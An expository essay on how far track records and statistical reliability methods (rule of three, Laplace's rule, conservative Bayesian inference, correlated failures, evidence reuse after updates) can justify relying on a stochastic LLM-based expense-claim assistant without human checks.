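# Can track records establish trust in stochastic AI systems?

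## What a track record is and why sampled AI systems complicate it

A track record is a system's observed successes and failures on past tasks, together with what is known about the conditions. Engineers use track records to judge pumps and aircraft software, and employers use them to judge staff. It seems reasonable to use them in a similar way for AI systems built on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from a great deal of text and respond to requests by producing more text. But a language model's output is partly random, so a success today doesn't guarantee success on the same task tomorrow. The company that runs the model can also change it while keeping its name. And a system can do very well on one kind of task and badly on another that looks similar.

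Suppose a company has an AI assistant that handles expense claims. For each claim, the assistant reads a form and some photographed receipts, compares them with the company's travel policy, and either approves an amount for payment or sends the claim back. The owner has checked every decision herself, and the last 300 were all correct. She is tired of checking and would like to stop.

Her 300 claims bear on three questions that are easy to run together. How often did the assistant succeed? 300 times out of 300; this is counting, and it can go wrong only if the checking was poor. How often will it succeed? Now she has to infer something about claims that nobody has submitted yet. Should she rely on it unchecked? That is a decision, and it depends on money as well as on probability. (Whether relying on an assistant is the same as trusting it is yet another matter.)

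If checking a claim takes $5 of a reviewer's time and catches every error, and a missed error costs $250 on average, checking pays for itself only when more than one claim in 50 is wrong. If a typical error costs $25,000 instead, the break-even point is one claim in 5,000. A run of 300 successes is good evidence against an error rate of one in 50 but almost no evidence against one in 5,000, so the same record could justify ending the checks in one company and not in another. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, likewise argue that the cost of failure should determine how much reliability to demand of ordinary software. Flight-control software in airliners is usually required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. Some nuclear protection systems, which act only when a reactor gets into a dangerous state, are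 limited to one failure in 10,000 demands.

### How the randomness gets in

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the formula:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

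Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the next step as a weighted random draw. The software adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete.

Suppose the assistant is about to write its verdict, only "approve" and "reject" are at all likely, and the score for "approve" is higher by 3. At a temperature of 1, the assistant writes "approve" about 95% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 99.8%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 82%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

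Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all randomness. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the randomness that designers add deliberately, by sampling, from the randomness that comes from the machinery, and a temperature of zero removes only the first. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that the load on a provider's servers varies, and with it the number of requests that the hardware processes together. That number can affect how the hardware groups its additions. Because computers round as they add, a different grouping shifts the scores very slightly, which is occasionally enough to change which option scores highest when two are nearly tied. Anthropic's *Migration guide*, written for programmers who use the company's Claude models, warns that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs". The setting is also disappearing.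 Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward reject any non-default temperature, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not support custom values either.

The assistant's wording can vary randomly without changing the result. It could phrase a correct decision in thousands of ways, and the owner would accept all of them. A claim's success probability is the combined probability of every output she would count as correct. In other words, it is the chance that one attempt at the claim succeeds, for a fixed system and a fixed way of judging success. This probability differs from claim to claim. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives 90% on one task and 50% on another as an illustration. For the expense assistant, it might be 99.99% for a clean train ticket and 80% for a crumpled restaurant bill in Hungarian. If the Hungarian bill appears once among the 300 claims,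 the record contains only one attempt at it, which happened to succeed.

What a track record shows depends on how each attempt was judged. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An expense assistant could likewise write "€48 approved" while the payment system sends €84. If the owner has read only the assistant's summaries and never opened the accounts, all she has is a record of 300 good summaries. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats reliability as relative to a stated definition of failure and scoring process. The paper also points out that language models, unlike traditional software, come with no specification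 that settles what counts as a failure.

Another difference is that if a traditional program fails once on a particular input (counting its internal state and timing as part of the input), it will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers still need probabilities because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or where the remaining faults are. A sampled model has that same uncertainty, plus uncertainty about which output will be drawn for a given input.

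A count of successes makes it hard to tell random failures from systematic ones. Suppose Assistant A has a 99% chance of success on every claim, while Assistant B is always right except on one odd receipt layout, which appears in one claim out of a hundred and which it always gets wrong. If claims arrive at random and each is attempted once, A and B are equally likely to process 300 in a row without an error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of average accuracy in general, which cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails randomly at the same rate. The owner would still want to treat A and B differently. Running each claim twice and comparing the answers would expose many of A's errors but none of B's, whereas B needs only a rule that sends the odd layout to a person. Running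 the same claims many times would show her which assistant she has. The statistical models in *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly separate the variation in test results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question.

### Reliability and the assumptions behind it

Reliability, in the sense that software engineers use, is the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapt this to language models by replacing the period with a number of future tasks. Let $p$ be the success probability averaged over the claims that come in. If claims arrive at random from a stable mix and the outcomes are independent, the reliability over the next $n$ claims is

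$$R(n) = p^n$$

The chance of an error-free run falls faster with length than people tend to expect. An assistant that is 99.9% accurate ($p = 0.999$) has a 74% chance of getting through another 300 claims without an error, and a 37% chance of getting through 1,000.

Reliability in this sense doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it fails often and harmlessly. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly to include consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the ability to predict failures, and limits on the harm failures cause. Readers who see an AI system described as "reliable" should therefore check which meaning the writer intended.

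The phrase "claims that come in" implies a particular mix of claims. Engineers describe this mix with an operational profile, which gives how often each kind of task occurs in actual use. For the expense assistant, it might be 60% train tickets, 30% hotel bills, 9% restaurant bills and 1% receipts in foreign currencies. The same assistant will have a different reliability in a company whose staff are always abroad.

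Trials are independent if, for a fixed success probability, the outcome of one does not affect the outcome of another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find this assumption appropriate when each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. They warn that it fails when memory or tool use links one task to the next. Suppose the expense assistant keeps notes on employees and wrongly records that Maria is paid in dollars. It may then make the same mistake on all her later claims. When errors cluster like this, a long run without errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if the trials were independent, because a cluster may simply not have started yet.

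Exchangeability is the assumption that past and future cases could trade places without changing what anyone expects of them. If the owner would make the same predictions after somebody shuffled the 300 old claims together with the next 300, she is treating the claims as exchangeable, and the old results can guide her about the new ones. If she hears that the company will open an office in Budapest next month, she will want to know which claims come from after the opening, so she is no longer treating them as exchangeable. She can assume exchangeability without knowing the success probability, and she learns from the record only because she does not know it. If she were already sure that every claim was an independent trial with a 99% chance of success, 300 successes would not change her expectations for claim 301.

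### Model, harness and endpoint

"The assistant" covers a model, a harness and an endpoint. The model is the trained network that turns text into token probabilities. The harness is the software around it: the instructions that accompany every claim, the tools for reading receipts and posting payments, the memory and the settings. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reports a common formula for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions: agent = model + harness. The endpoint is the address at which a provider serves the model, and what runs behind that address can change.

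If the owner replaces the model with a cheaper or better one, she knows she has done it. Changes to a harness are easier to miss, particularly if somebody else maintains it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from March 2026, when the company lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool Claude Code from high to medium. The models hadn't changed, but users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent.

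OpenAI offers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and tells customers that it will regularly update the underlying version. Customers who want stability can choose a snapshot, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page presents as a way to lock in one version and keep behaviour consistent. But the system behind a specific model name can still change. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. It kept the names the same and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. An assistant that reads photographed receipts through either model would have been a somewhat different system the next day, presumably a better one, though its old record could not show that.

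### How a clean record can mislead

The most familiar problem is that a good track record can be luck. An assistant that gets one claim in a hundred wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right. Checking more claims helps, and statistical theory can bound the failure rate consistent with a given run. Repeated attempts at the same claims show whether a past success was nearly certain or lucky.

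None of this protects the owner if the system has changed since. A record of 3,000 successes instead of 300 would only describe the old system more precisely. She needs a log of versions and settings, the provider's notices of changes, and a way to detect unannounced changes, such as a fixed set of test claims with known answers that she reruns on a schedule. Anthropic recommends this for agents in general, advising developers to move tasks that an agent has come to pass almost every time into a set they run continuously to catch drift, a change in behaviour over time.

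The mix of claims can also change while the assistant stays the same. Suppose it succeeds on 99.9% of domestic claims and 90% of foreign ones, and that 1% of claims are foreign. About 0.2% of all claims then go wrong, and a run of 300 without an error is slightly more likely than not. If the Budapest office then opens and foreign claims rise to 30%, the error rate rises about fifteenfold, to about 3%, and the owner should expect around nine errors in the next 300 claims. She could hardly have predicted this from her record, which probably contained only about three foreign claims.

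Littlewood and Strigini write that for ordinary software, failure-free operation in one context usually gives no basis for claiming acceptable performance in another, even a similar one. NIST similarly distinguishes an AI system's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The owner's 300 claims might support a conclusion about similar claims, but Hungarian restaurant bills mostly fall outside that population. To learn about those bills, she could break down the old record by kind of claim and test the system on the kinds that are about to become common. Research on whether success at one kind of task predicts success at another is also relevant.

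Her decision to stop checking every claim could also change the mix. While she checks everything, employees have a reason to submit tidy and honest claims. Once they learn that nobody looks, some may get careless, and a few may submit invented receipts. All 300 successes come from the period when she was checking. If she kept checking a random tenth of the claims, she would preserve some of the incentive to be careful and honest, and she would collect evidence about the claims people submit under the new arrangement.

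## What a run of successes proves about an unchanging system

Suppose the owner keeps the same model and harness, the same kinds of claim keep arriving in the same proportions, each claim is an independent trial, and her checking has caught every error. These assumptions are generous, but they let us calculate exactly what 300 successes prove, and then see how wrong that result becomes when one of the assumptions fails.

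### The rule of three

Let $q$ be the assistant's failure rate, which is $1-p$, so that the chance of getting $n$ claims right in a row is $(1-q)^n$. With a failure rate of 2%, a run of 300 has only a 0.2% chance, so the owner can more or less rule out 2%. With a failure rate of 0.1%, a clean run is more likely than not, so she can't rule that out at all. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at the failure rate for which a clean run would have had a 5% chance:

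$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05$, which is about $-3$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is very close to $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after 300 successes and no failures is 3/300, or 1%. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3, and the bound rises to 1.5%. Ladkin (2015) tabulates the same rule for engineers in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. Showing that software fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%.

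At $250 per missed error, the break-even point was one wrong claim in 50. Ruling out an error rate that high takes about 150 checked claims with no errors, and the owner has twice that many. At $25,000 per missed error, the break-even point was one in 5,000, which takes 15,000 error-free claims to rule out. Checking that many at 300 claims a month would take more than four years.

If one of the 300 had been wrong, she would look for the failure rate at which a record at least that good (no errors, or one) has a 5% chance:

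$$(1-q)^{300} + 300\,q\,(1-q)^{299} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 1.6%. To bring the bound back down to 1%, she would need about 473 claims with only that one error, so the first error means she needs roughly 170 more successes.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the failure rate were above the 95% bound of 1%, a clean run this long would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. This is a weaker claim than a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%, which is roughly how Ladkin describes confidence levels. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a vendor builds 1,000 assistants that all get 2% of claims wrong, and tests each on 300 claims. About two will finish without an error, and those two will have a 95% bound of 1% despite their true failure rate of 2%. A buyer who sees only their records can't tell that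 the bounds are wrong.

### Predicting the next claims

To say how probable a failure rate is, the owner needs a prior. The simplest one treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each success then reduces the weight on a failure rate $q$ by a factor of $1-q$, so after $n$ successes the weight is proportional to $(1-q)^n$. The chance that the next $m$ claims all succeed is the average of $(1-q)^m$ under those weights:

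$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n+m}\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n}\,dq} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

For a single claim ($m=1$) this is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, a formula due to Pierre-Simon Laplace. After 300 successes, the chance that claim 301 succeeds is 301/302, or 99.7%. But the chance that the next 300 claims all succeed is 301/601, just over one half, and for the next 1,000 it is 23%.

If the owner knew that the failure rate was exactly 1 in 302, she would expect another clean run of 300 only 37% of the time. She gets 50% because she doesn't know the rate, and each further success would be evidence that it is lower than she thought, which makes the next success a little more likely. If one of the first 300 claims had been wrong, the same calculation would give a 25% chance that the next 300 are clean, half the chance she gets with no errors.

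The uniform prior also gives a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%, which the rule of three alone could not establish. This agreement with the rule of three's 1% figure depends on the prior, so an owner who already knew that most assistants of this kind get 2% of claims wrong should be less confident.

### Very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave the classic answer to how far this sort of evidence can go in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Their examples include equipment in airliners, air traffic control and urban trains, where the permitted failure rates are so low that nobody could expect to see a failure during testing. They considered the best possible test result, $t_0$ hours with no failure, and asked how likely the software is to run for a further $t$ hours without failing.

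They assumed that the software fails at a constant but unknown rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and described an observer's prior beliefs about $\lambda$ by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two settings, $a$ and $b$. Loosely, holding such a prior is like having already watched the software fail $a$ times in $b$ hours. After $t_0$ clean hours, the chance of surviving at least $t$ more is

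$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

To represent ignorance, one would like to shrink $a$ and $b$ to zero, as if there were no earlier evidence. With no failures in the data, the calculation then breaks down, because the posterior probabilities no longer add up to 1. Littlewood and Strigini instead gave every value of $\lambda$ equal weight, which leads to

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

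This is the continuous counterpart of Laplace's rule. Setting $t = t_0$ shows that however long the software has run without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. An observer with no other evidence would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but not enough to finish the test before a product goes into service.

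Littlewood and Strigini conceded that nobody is quite so ignorant. They then considered an observer who sees only 1,000 hours without failure and ends up giving the software an even chance of lasting a million, and asked what she must have believed beforehand. One prior that works, with $a = 0.11$ and $b = 837.2$, already gives the software a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The testing raises this only to 50%, so she held nearly all of her final confidence before it began. Other priors that work start even closer to 50%.

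Confidence in very high reliability must therefore come mainly from sources other than testing, and the paper considers several. One is a good development method, but Laplace's rule applies there too. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product eight times out of eight, an observer with no other grounds should give the ninth product a 90% chance of being reliable enough, which is far too low for an airliner. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description, but the description may not match the world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but less than one might hope.

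The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can do. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that their earlier paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, as some readers thought. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. In such long tests, other doubts become more important, such as whether the procedure that marks the answers is trustworthy. The owner could run 15,000 old claims through the assistant in a weekend, but she would need 15,000 answers that she knows to be right. If her marking catches only 80% of errors, then 300 apparent successes bound the failure rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. If her marking never catches one kind of error, the run gives her no evidence of how common that kind is.

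The 1993 paper also suggests avoiding the need for such extreme reliability from the software, which is probably the best advice available to the owner. If the assistant can approve only claims below $250 and sends the rest to a person, a $25,000 overpayment can't come from a claim it approves alone, and she no longer needs evidence about one error in 5,000.

### Starting from the worst prior

The uniform prior was convenient, but the owner had no particular reason to believe it. Zhao and colleagues point out that specifying a complete prior usually requires assumptions that nobody can justify. These assumptions can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures, though they may do no harm when there are many, because the data then outweigh the prior.

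Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only the part of the prior that she can defend, considers every complete prior compatible with it, and reports the worst conclusion that any of them gives. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) works out a simple case in which the assessor states only one number, $P_0$, the prior probability that the software has no faults. Software without faults never fails, but software with faults could have any failure rate.

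The worst prior turns out to put all the remaining probability on one failure rate $q$. After $n$ successes, the chance that the next $m$ tasks also succeed is then

$$\frac{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^{n}}$$

and the only thing left to find is the value of $q$ that makes this smallest. Take $P_0 = 50\%$, with 300 past successes and 300 future claims:

| Failure rate $q$ if there are faults | Chance that a faulty system passes the first 300 | Chance that the next 300 all succeed |
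|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 96% |
| 0.29% | 41% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 98.5% |

A system that fails on 10% of claims would almost certainly have failed at least once in 300, so a clean run of that length is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. A system that fails once in 10,000 claims would probably have had a clean run, but it will probably handle the next 300 claims without a failure too. The worst case is a rate of about one failure in 340 claims, which is low enough for a clean run to be plausible but high enough to make a failure likely soon. Suppose the owner gave the system a 50% chance of having no faults before the run. Even if a faulty system would fail at that worst-case rate, the next 300 claims have an 83% chance of being clean. To rely on that figure, she has to defend only the 50%, not the rest of her prior.

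A uniform prior looks more cautious than it is. Suppose she keeps the 50% chance of no faults and spreads the rest evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 100%. She then expects a faulty assistant to get half of its claims wrong on average, but 300 successes all but rule out failure rates that high. The formula therefore gives a 99.8% chance that the next 300 claims will all be correct, compared with 83% in the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo call this kind of caution deceptive.

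The prior chance of no faults matters most over long periods. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving $m$ tasks as

$$P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^m$$

The second term shrinks as $m$ grows, but the first does not. In the example, the guaranteed chance that the next 3,000 claims are all clean is still 60%, whereas Laplace's rule gives 9%. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation regulators reason. Regulators want no catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type, perhaps a billion flights, and flight tests before certification might provide a thousand. But at first they only need confidence in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months go well, the added experience supports confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet. The owner could proceed in the same way. With 3,000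 clean claims instead of 300, the guaranteed chance that her next 300 are all clean would rise from 83% to 97%.

The 83% assumes $P_0 = 50\%$, and with $P_0 = 10\%$ it drops to 48%. Strigini and Povyakalo show that a very low failure rate can stand in for perfection, which a sampled language model probably can't achieve because softmax gives every token some probability. If the good half of the owner's prior means one error in 100,000 claims instead of none, the 83% barely changes. But she still lacks a reason to believe in the good half. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for one in the simple conventional components that designers put around a learned system. A short program that refuses any payment over a limit might well have no faults, though that would support confidence only about payments over the limit.

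This argument no longer holds after the first error. Software without faults can't fail, so one failure rules out the possibility that the system is fault-free, and the worst remaining case is a system that nearly always fails. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this on the grounds that when a product with a reputation for perfection fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the fault. Everyone expects an expense assistant to make occasional mistakes, so the method needs a fuller prior in that case.

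Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many successes an assessor needs to be 99% confident that the next 46 tasks will all succeed. With a uniform prior and no failures, she needs 4,602. When they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate (below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000) and take the worst case within each range, the requirement rises to 46,861. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. An assessor who uses the uniform prior for convenience may therefore ask for about a tenth of the evidence that her actual beliefs justify.

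### When errors come in streaks

Everything so far has treated the claims as independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop that assumption by adding one number to the model: the chance $s$ that an error is immediately followed by another error. If the overall failure rate stays at $q$, the chance of a clean run of $n$ becomes

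$$(1-q)\left(1-\frac{(1-s)\,q}{1-q}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $s = q$, an error doesn't change the chance that the next claim is wrong, and the formula reduces to $(1-q)^n$. As $s$ grows, the same number of errors fall into fewer, longer streaks, with longer clean runs between them. An assistant that gets 2% of claims wrong has a 0.2% chance of 300 successes in a row if its errors are independent. If half of its errors are followed by another, the chance is 4.6%. If 90% are, so that streaks average ten errors, the chance is 53%. At that 90% rate, 300 clean claims give a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 9%, compared with 1% for independent errors.

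Salako and Zhao next consider an assessor who is unsure whether outcomes are correlated. In one example, she puts the chance of positive correlation at only 5% and wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Her worst-case confidence at first rises with each clean test, much as it would under independence, but then levels off and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because even a good system with independent failures should fail sooner or later. After an extremely long clean run, the more likely explanation is that the outcomes are all tied together, perhaps because the tests are too easy or the marking misses failures. In that case, the run provides hardly any evidence about the failure rate.

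This result concerns what an assessor can't rule out, including correlation so strong that every test repeats the result of the one before. It matters more for tests of tens of thousands of demands than for 300 claims. Salako and Zhao also mention preliminary results in which the problem largely goes away if the software has some prior chance of being free of faults. Still, the mechanism is real, and Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that in some cases a perfect record supports less confidence than a record with some failures. A few isolated errors among many successes show that the checker can detect errors and that errors don't come in long streaks.

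They also list reasons why failures cluster in practice. Difficult inputs tend to arrive together, and one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. The owner can deal with corrupted state by starting a fresh session for each claim, but she has to look through her 300 claims to find related ones. If 40 of them are bills from the same hotel after the same conference, they are closer to one test than to 40.

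### What the error log leaves out

The discussion so far has treated all errors alike. But the assistant can fail by paying a claim it should have rejected or by rejecting one it should have paid, and an owner who writes only "1 error" in her log loses that distinction. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that she may not be able to make up for the loss by being cautious.

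Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that decides when to intervene. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. Before any failure occurs, all their analyses require the same number of clean decisions, whether or not the log would record the type of failure. After one failure, the analyses differ on how many more clean decisions would restore the assessor's confidence to 95%. If the log omits the type, the worst-case analysis gives a finite and fairly modest number. If the log records it, the number can be a thousand times larger, and under weaker prior assumptions no number is enough.

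Leaving the type of failure out of the log can make software look better than it should. Suppose the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor practically never raises a false alarm, and that its few failures are all missed dangers. If the log records a false alarm, the monitor is almost certainly not a good one, and later successes can't change that. If the log records only that a failure occurred, she can't draw that conclusion. Conservative inference guarantees the worst case only for the evidence and the model that go into it. When the types are missing, the paper's remedy is to calculate the answer for every possible combination of types and report the lowest.

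The infinite requirement comes from an extremely suspicious prior, and few people would start from one when judging an expense assistant. The practical advice is still easy to follow. The owner should record the type of each error, the kind of claim and the amount, because she will have trouble reconstructing these details later.

### Do statistics apply to software at all?

Some engineers reject this approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that it applies methods designed for hardware to software, which doesn't corrode or wear out. Software fails because someone made a mistake in it, and it fails every time the same circumstances recur. They object in particular to the assumption that the chance of success is the same on every run.

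They give two examples of programs that fail after a long run of successes. The first program counts its runs in a 16-bit counter, which can't go above 65,535. It works 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter returns to zero and the program fails. Laplace's rule would have given that run a 99.998% chance of success. The second program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then fails the next day.

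The standard reply, which Daniels and Tudor quote from a 2016 paper by Ladkin and Littlewood, is that although software fails systematically, it is uncertain when it will receive an input that makes it fail. If such inputs arrive at random, failures look random to anyone who doesn't know which inputs cause them. The reply is stronger for a sampled language model because its output is also random. The owner could submit the same receipt twice and get one right answer and one wrong one.

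That seems right, but it doesn't cover the counter or the leap day. In both cases, the next run differed from all the earlier ones in a way that mattered and that nobody had noticed, so past and future runs were not exchangeable. Randomness in the output doesn't protect the expense assistant from this problem. If all 300 claims are from March to June, none includes a trip over New Year, when the travel allowances change, and the assistant might get every such trip wrong.

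Ladkin defends the statistical approach but is almost as strict about it as its critics. He requires that future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, that the software start each task from a known state (or at least behave as if it did), and that somebody detect every failure. He describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. He concludes that meeting the conditions looks nearly infeasible for an operating system, which carries a lot of internal state from one moment to the next. The critics Daniels and Tudor allow that the statistics might be valid for a simple safety interlock with no memory. The two sides disagree more about how often real software meets the conditions than about the mathematics.

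Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on careful development and formal proof. Their main evidence is that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to implement its requirements. This is a good argument, but it is itself the track record of a development method, and it raises the same questions about sample size and similarity as a program's track record. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that claiming one set of practices gives better assurance than another is already a claim about probabilities. Daniels and Tudor's approach is also mostly unavailable for the expense assistant, because there is no specification of a correct decision to prove it against. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that evidence from operation matters more for machine learning in general, because machine learning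 rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance.

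## How much of a record survives a change of system or use

Suppose the vendor replaces the model behind the expense assistant the day after the 300th claim. The owner could credit the new assistant with all 300 successes or start again from zero.

If she keeps the whole record, she ignores the chance that the update broke something. Suppose one update in ten introduces a fault that makes 5% of claims wrong. She can't tell from the old successes whether this is one of the bad updates, so the chance that the next 300 claims are all correct is at most about 90%, even if the old record ran to a million claims.

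If she discards the whole record at every update, frequent updates will stop her from learning much. With 300 claims a month and an update every two weeks, no version would handle more than about 150 claims. By the rule of three, her upper bound on the error rate would never fall below 2%, even after ten years without a mistake. That bound seems far too pessimistic if most of the updates changed very little.

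Safety rules differ on how much a record counts after a change. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows "proven in use" arguments only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider it reasonable to call this too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old experience is still relevant, though less so. Other rules require a comparison with what came before. In the United States, a maker of medical devices can get simplified approval by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as it was. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing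 Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that such rules don't specify how much weight a judgement of equivalence should carry once there is new evidence. In practice, assessors often reuse all of the old evidence or none of it.

### Trust inherited from earlier products

A vendor's record of good updates is limited evidence that the next one will be good. Under Laplace's rule, which Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, the chance of another success after $n$ successes in a row is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If the vendor's last four versions all had error rates below 1%, the fifth has a 5/6 chance, or 83%, of being as good. Reaching 99% would take 98 good versions in a row. Establishing that each version was good would take about 300 checked claims, or more than 29,000 in all.

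Even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product belongs in the same class as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini asked how similar building an automatic landing system is to building an electronic flight-control system, and knew of no convincing way to measure it. The expense assistant's owner has the same problem if the vendor's four good updates were small adjustments and the fifth is a newly trained model.

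Engineers in other fields often build trust by improving a product in small steps. They find the part that fails most, redesign it, test the new part by itself, and conclude that the whole product is better. That conclusion can be wrong even for machinery, since strengthening one part of a structure may shift the strain to another part that can't take it. It is more easily wrong for software, because a repair may introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

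Successful repairs also help less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

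The stepwise argument works best when the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. That might be true after a small change to the assistant's harness, such as a new rule that sends all claims above $250 to a person. It is probably not true after the model is retrained, because training can alter its behaviour on every kind of claim. If the owner has a second program that looks for mistakes, that program's record doesn't automatically carry over to the new model either. Zhao and colleagues point out that when the learned part of a driverless car changes, so do the failures that its safety system has to catch. A better model might make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot.

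### Linking two failure rates

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, looked for an option between keeping a record and discarding it. Engineers often believe, and can sometimes justify, that a new system is probably no worse than the existing one. They used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much this belief should add to confidence in the new system's reliability.

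Zhao and colleagues' version of the method starts from two beliefs that the expense assistant's owner held before counting any successes. She was 80% sure that the old assistant's failure rate, $q_A$, met a demanding goal of at most 0.1%. She was also 90% sure that the new assistant's failure rate, $q_B$, was no higher than $q_A$. She wants to know how confident she can be that $q_B$ is at most 1%.

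Many joint priors for the two rates fit her beliefs. Zhao and colleagues proved that the one giving the lowest confidence has only three possibilities. With the owner's numbers, and allowing that the old assistant might have been perfect, they are:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Prior weight | Chance of 300 old successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 70% | 74% |
| just over 1% | just over 1% | 20% | 5% |
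| 0 | just over 1% | 10% | 100% |

Only the top row is good news about the new assistant. After $n_A$ successes from the old assistant and $n_B$ from the new one, with no failures, the worst-case confidence is therefore

$$\frac{0.7\,(0.999)^{n_A+n_B}}{0.7\,(0.999)^{n_A+n_B} + 0.2\,(0.99)^{n_A+n_B} + 0.1\,(0.99)^{n_B}}$$

With no record, her confidence is 70%. The 300 old successes raise it to 83% because they make the case in the middle row much less likely. About 78 successes from the new assistant, with no old record, would have given her the same confidence, so in this example each new success is worth nearly four old ones. If the new assistant then gets its first 100 claims right, her confidence rises to 92%, compared with 85% without the old record.

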